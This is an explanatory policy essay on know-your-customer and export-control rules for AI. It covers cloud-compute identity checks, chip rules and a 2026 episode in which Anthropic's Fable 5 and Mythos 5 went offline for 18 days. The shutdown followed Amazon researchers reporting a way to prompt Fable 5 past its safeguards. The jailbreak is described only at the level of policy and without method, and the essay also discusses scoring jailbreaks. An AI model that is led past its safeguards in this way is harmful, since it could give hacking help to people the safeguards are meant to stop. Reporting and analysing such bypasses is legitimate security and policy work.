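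Anthropic could identify who paid for Claude in this story, but some of the agents ran on an open-weight model that needs no account. Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie every action by an AI to a responsible person. They compare this to know-your-customer rules for banks and argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

### Checking who trains models

A government can also check the people who train AI models. They are easier to find than users, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips for months, while using one takes a cheap subscription. But the two kinds of check cover different people. A review of large computer rentals would miss a fraudster who pays $20 a month for a chatbot, and a company that trains its own model doesn't need an account with OpenAI.

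The main American proposal for KYC in computing would have covered some of both. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, proposed a rule for companies that rent out computers over the internet. The law firm Blank Rome describes three parts:

- US providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a customer identification program, much as banks do.
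- The Commerce Department could restrict or forbid sales to certain foreigners, or to people in certain countries.
- Providers would have to report foreigners they knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The identification program would have reached some users of open-weight models. A gang that downloaded such a model and ran it on rented servers would have had to get past the provider's identity check, though a gang with its own computers would not.

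Lawyers expected the rule to be a heavy burden. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues pointed out that the rule's definition of a cloud provider was broad enough to include services that translate web addresses or speed up web pages. Although the proposal was aimed at foreigners, a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for some information.

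The proposal seems to have stalled. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) links no final rule to it, though the site is automated and could have missed one. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, but a March 2026 notice on GovInfo still listed the 2021 order among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. The department may therefore still have the authority to require identification.

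### Chips and rented computing power

Rules on chips have gone further. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but it kept many of the same KYC conditions in individual deals over foreign data centers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* adds that chip exporters must find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

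A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them in another country. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company suspected of selling such access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents a new rule as a way to stop such rentals.

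The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a license.

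At a third of their top speed, 760 such chips would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ calculations, a common threshold in proposals for regulating AI training. A company could try to get around the limit by renting from several operators, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. The rule makes this harder by counting linked data centers together, and unlinked ones are poorly suited to training a single model.

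In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose extending KYC to buyers of large amounts of computing power worldwide, as part of a system that could halt dangerous training runs. The system would also track chips after sale. They acknowledge that any fixed threshold would become outdated as training gets more efficient, and they don't assume that governments are ready to agree to such a system.

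Unlike checks on users, checks on who trains models can work before a model exists. Once a company has published a model's files, a government can't take them back.

### The executive order of June 2

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had refused to sign on May 21, hours before the planned signing. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

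*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before other trusted partners got it. The developer could choose those partners together with officials.

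The order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the covered models where appropriate. But it stated that nothing in its section on new models authorized a mandatory license or advance approval for releasing a model.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, when agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the framework. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials had told the company the release would be the order's first test case.

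Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

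On June 12 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic needed the government's permission before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the controls covered foreign students in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees.

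Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not her citizenship. A passport shows citizenship, but many Americans don't have one, and an ordinary driver's license usually doesn't prove it. Because Anthropic lacked the authenticator that the order required, it had taken both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m., much as a smart gun may lock when it can't identify its user.

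Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that was his goal, a perfect nationality check would have let Anthropic obey the letter without giving Lutnick what he wanted.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks were at an impasse. According to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, while the NSA and CAISI found its changes insufficient and asked for more. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled the models (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on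 July 1 with its stricter classifier.

The Commerce Department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to share information about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government tests.

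### Why the government acted

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Dawn reported. A senior official told Fox Business that the controls resulted from Anthropic's "recklessness" in not taking the government's concerns seriously. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

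People close to Anthropic denied this. They told Fox Business that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that the first call included a demand to withdraw Fable 5 but no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Outsiders can't settle this dispute about a few hours of phone calls.

Officials already distrusted the way Anthropic chose its customers. The administration had approved the company's list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said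 there was no basis for linking it to China.

An identity check would not have helped with that company, because nobody doubted who it was. The government suspected something about its connections that Anthropic may have had no way of knowing. A bank has a similar problem when a check on a customer's name finds nothing, though for some risks the government gives banks lists of people to refuse.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that "Anthropic now finds itself on a Pentagon blacklist" while also under controls meant to keep its models from foreigners. Sacks denied that the dispute and the controls were connected, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White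 House to shut down* (2026).

### What critics objected to

Critics doubted that the bypass was dangerous enough to justify the order. Anthropic found that weaker models could write the exploit described in Amazon's report, and that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. On this evidence, the order kept foreigners from getting help that they could get from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

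Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot to lose. But according to IAPP, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls and said that other leading models had the same weakness. Fox Business, however, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. Anthropic found nothing that serious in Amazon's report.

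Nobody had finished testing the bypass by June 12, so officials could reasonably have worried that, having worked on a minor request, it would also work on a dangerous one. That would justify a pause of a few days, but it is a weaker reason for a rule about nationality, because an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a Russian one. Since few users work for hostile governments, nearly everyone the rule locked out was harmless.

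The legal basis was uncertain too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write the export laws for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. The Commerce Department's past positions support his view. According to a note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. It had also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it, which is how people use Claude.

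Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered goods. This objection is strong for open-weight models but weaker for hosted ones. Anthropic cut off access to its hosted model worldwide in about five hours, though it could not control access by nationality.

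### The five questions applied

New Jersey's smart-gun law suggested asking of any access mandate what triggers it, whether the technology works, who pays for going first, what happens to the alternatives, and who is exempt. The answers differ a good deal between the June order, the 2024 cloud proposal and the tiers that AI companies run voluntarily:

| | June 12 export controls | Cloud proposal | Voluntary tiers |
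|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One reported bypass, as judged by officials | A final rule, with a date known in advance | Each company's own decision |
| Does the check work? | No nationality check existed | Banks use similar ones, though criminals can hide behind other people | Yes, with errors |
| Who pays for going first? | Mostly Anthropic | Nobody in the US, but foreign rivals gain | A company that asks for more than its rivals do |
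| Alternatives | Older Claude models, rivals' models, open-weight models | Foreign providers, privately owned computers | The ordinary service, rivals' models, open-weight models |
| Who is exempt? | Americans on paper, but at first nobody in practice | Customers of foreign providers | Users of the ordinary service avoid most checks |

The June trigger was in some ways worse than New Jersey's. That law at least defined the event that would start the countdown, while nobody could know in advance how serious a bypass had to be for the government to act. Many security experts think that every current model is open to some kind of jailbreak, so officials could have found similar grounds against any leading company. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that the industry score each jailbreak on four things:

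- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. With an agreed score, companies could know in advance what would prompt the government to intervene, though they would have an interest in scoring their own failures low.

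The trigger also discourages people from reporting problems. Amazon's researchers reported a bypass, as AI companies ask outsiders to do, and Amazon's own staff lost access to the model as a result. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that the company had "snitched". Researchers who find another bypass may hesitate to report it, though a competitor of the model's developer may be glad to.

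The controls named only Anthropic, but they affected other companies too. In early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company held daily technical talks with the government, according to Axios. When Lutnick announced Fable 5's return, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Less than a month earlier, the president had signed an order that avoided creating an approval requirement. Lutnick did not break that order, because he used a separate power, but afterward a company planning a release could hardly treat the voluntary framework as entirely voluntary.

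The cloud proposal does better on most of the questions. Providers would all have known the date and faced the same duty, and banks have long experience with similar checks. Its weaknesses are its breadth and the foreign providers it leaves out. The November chip rule falls in between. It sets a numerical threshold and depends on where a company is based, which is much easier to check than the nationality of a hundred million people.

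### Does a company lose customers by checking first?

Colt and Smith & Wesson lost customers before they had a smart gun to sell, but the first AI companies to vet users for advanced hacking tools seem to have attracted customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was already vetting people for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

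The difference is probably that passing the check gave a company a better tool, while a smart gun fires the same bullet as an ordinary one.

A company could lose customers by making them pass a check to keep access they already have. Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year from ordinary users, and 5 percent of those users would leave a company that demanded a passport if its rival didn't. The first company to ask would lose $500 million a year. If both asked, most of the 5 percent would have little reason to switch. Neither company has much reason to go first, which may be why both strictly check everyone only in the higher tiers.

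OpenAI and Anthropic have removed part of this penalty by adopting similar programs. A penetration tester who leaves Anthropic to avoid its paperwork will also face paperwork at OpenAI. But the companies adopted these programs voluntarily, and either could loosen its checks to win customers from the other, while a bank that did so would risk a fine.

The June shutdown may have given AI companies another reason to check more people. A company that already knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans, unless Lutnick had found another way to stop it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make another order easier to obey, and perhaps easier for a government to issue.

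Anthropic wants laws that apply equally to all the leading developers. Such laws would remove the disadvantage of going first, but they would also suit a company that already has the staff and systems to comply. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win regulation that favors it. A shared rule can both protect the public and burden small competitors.

Even a binding know-your-customer rule for hosted models would not cover open-weight ones, so anyone who wanted to avoid the checks could still download a model a few months behind the best hosted ones.
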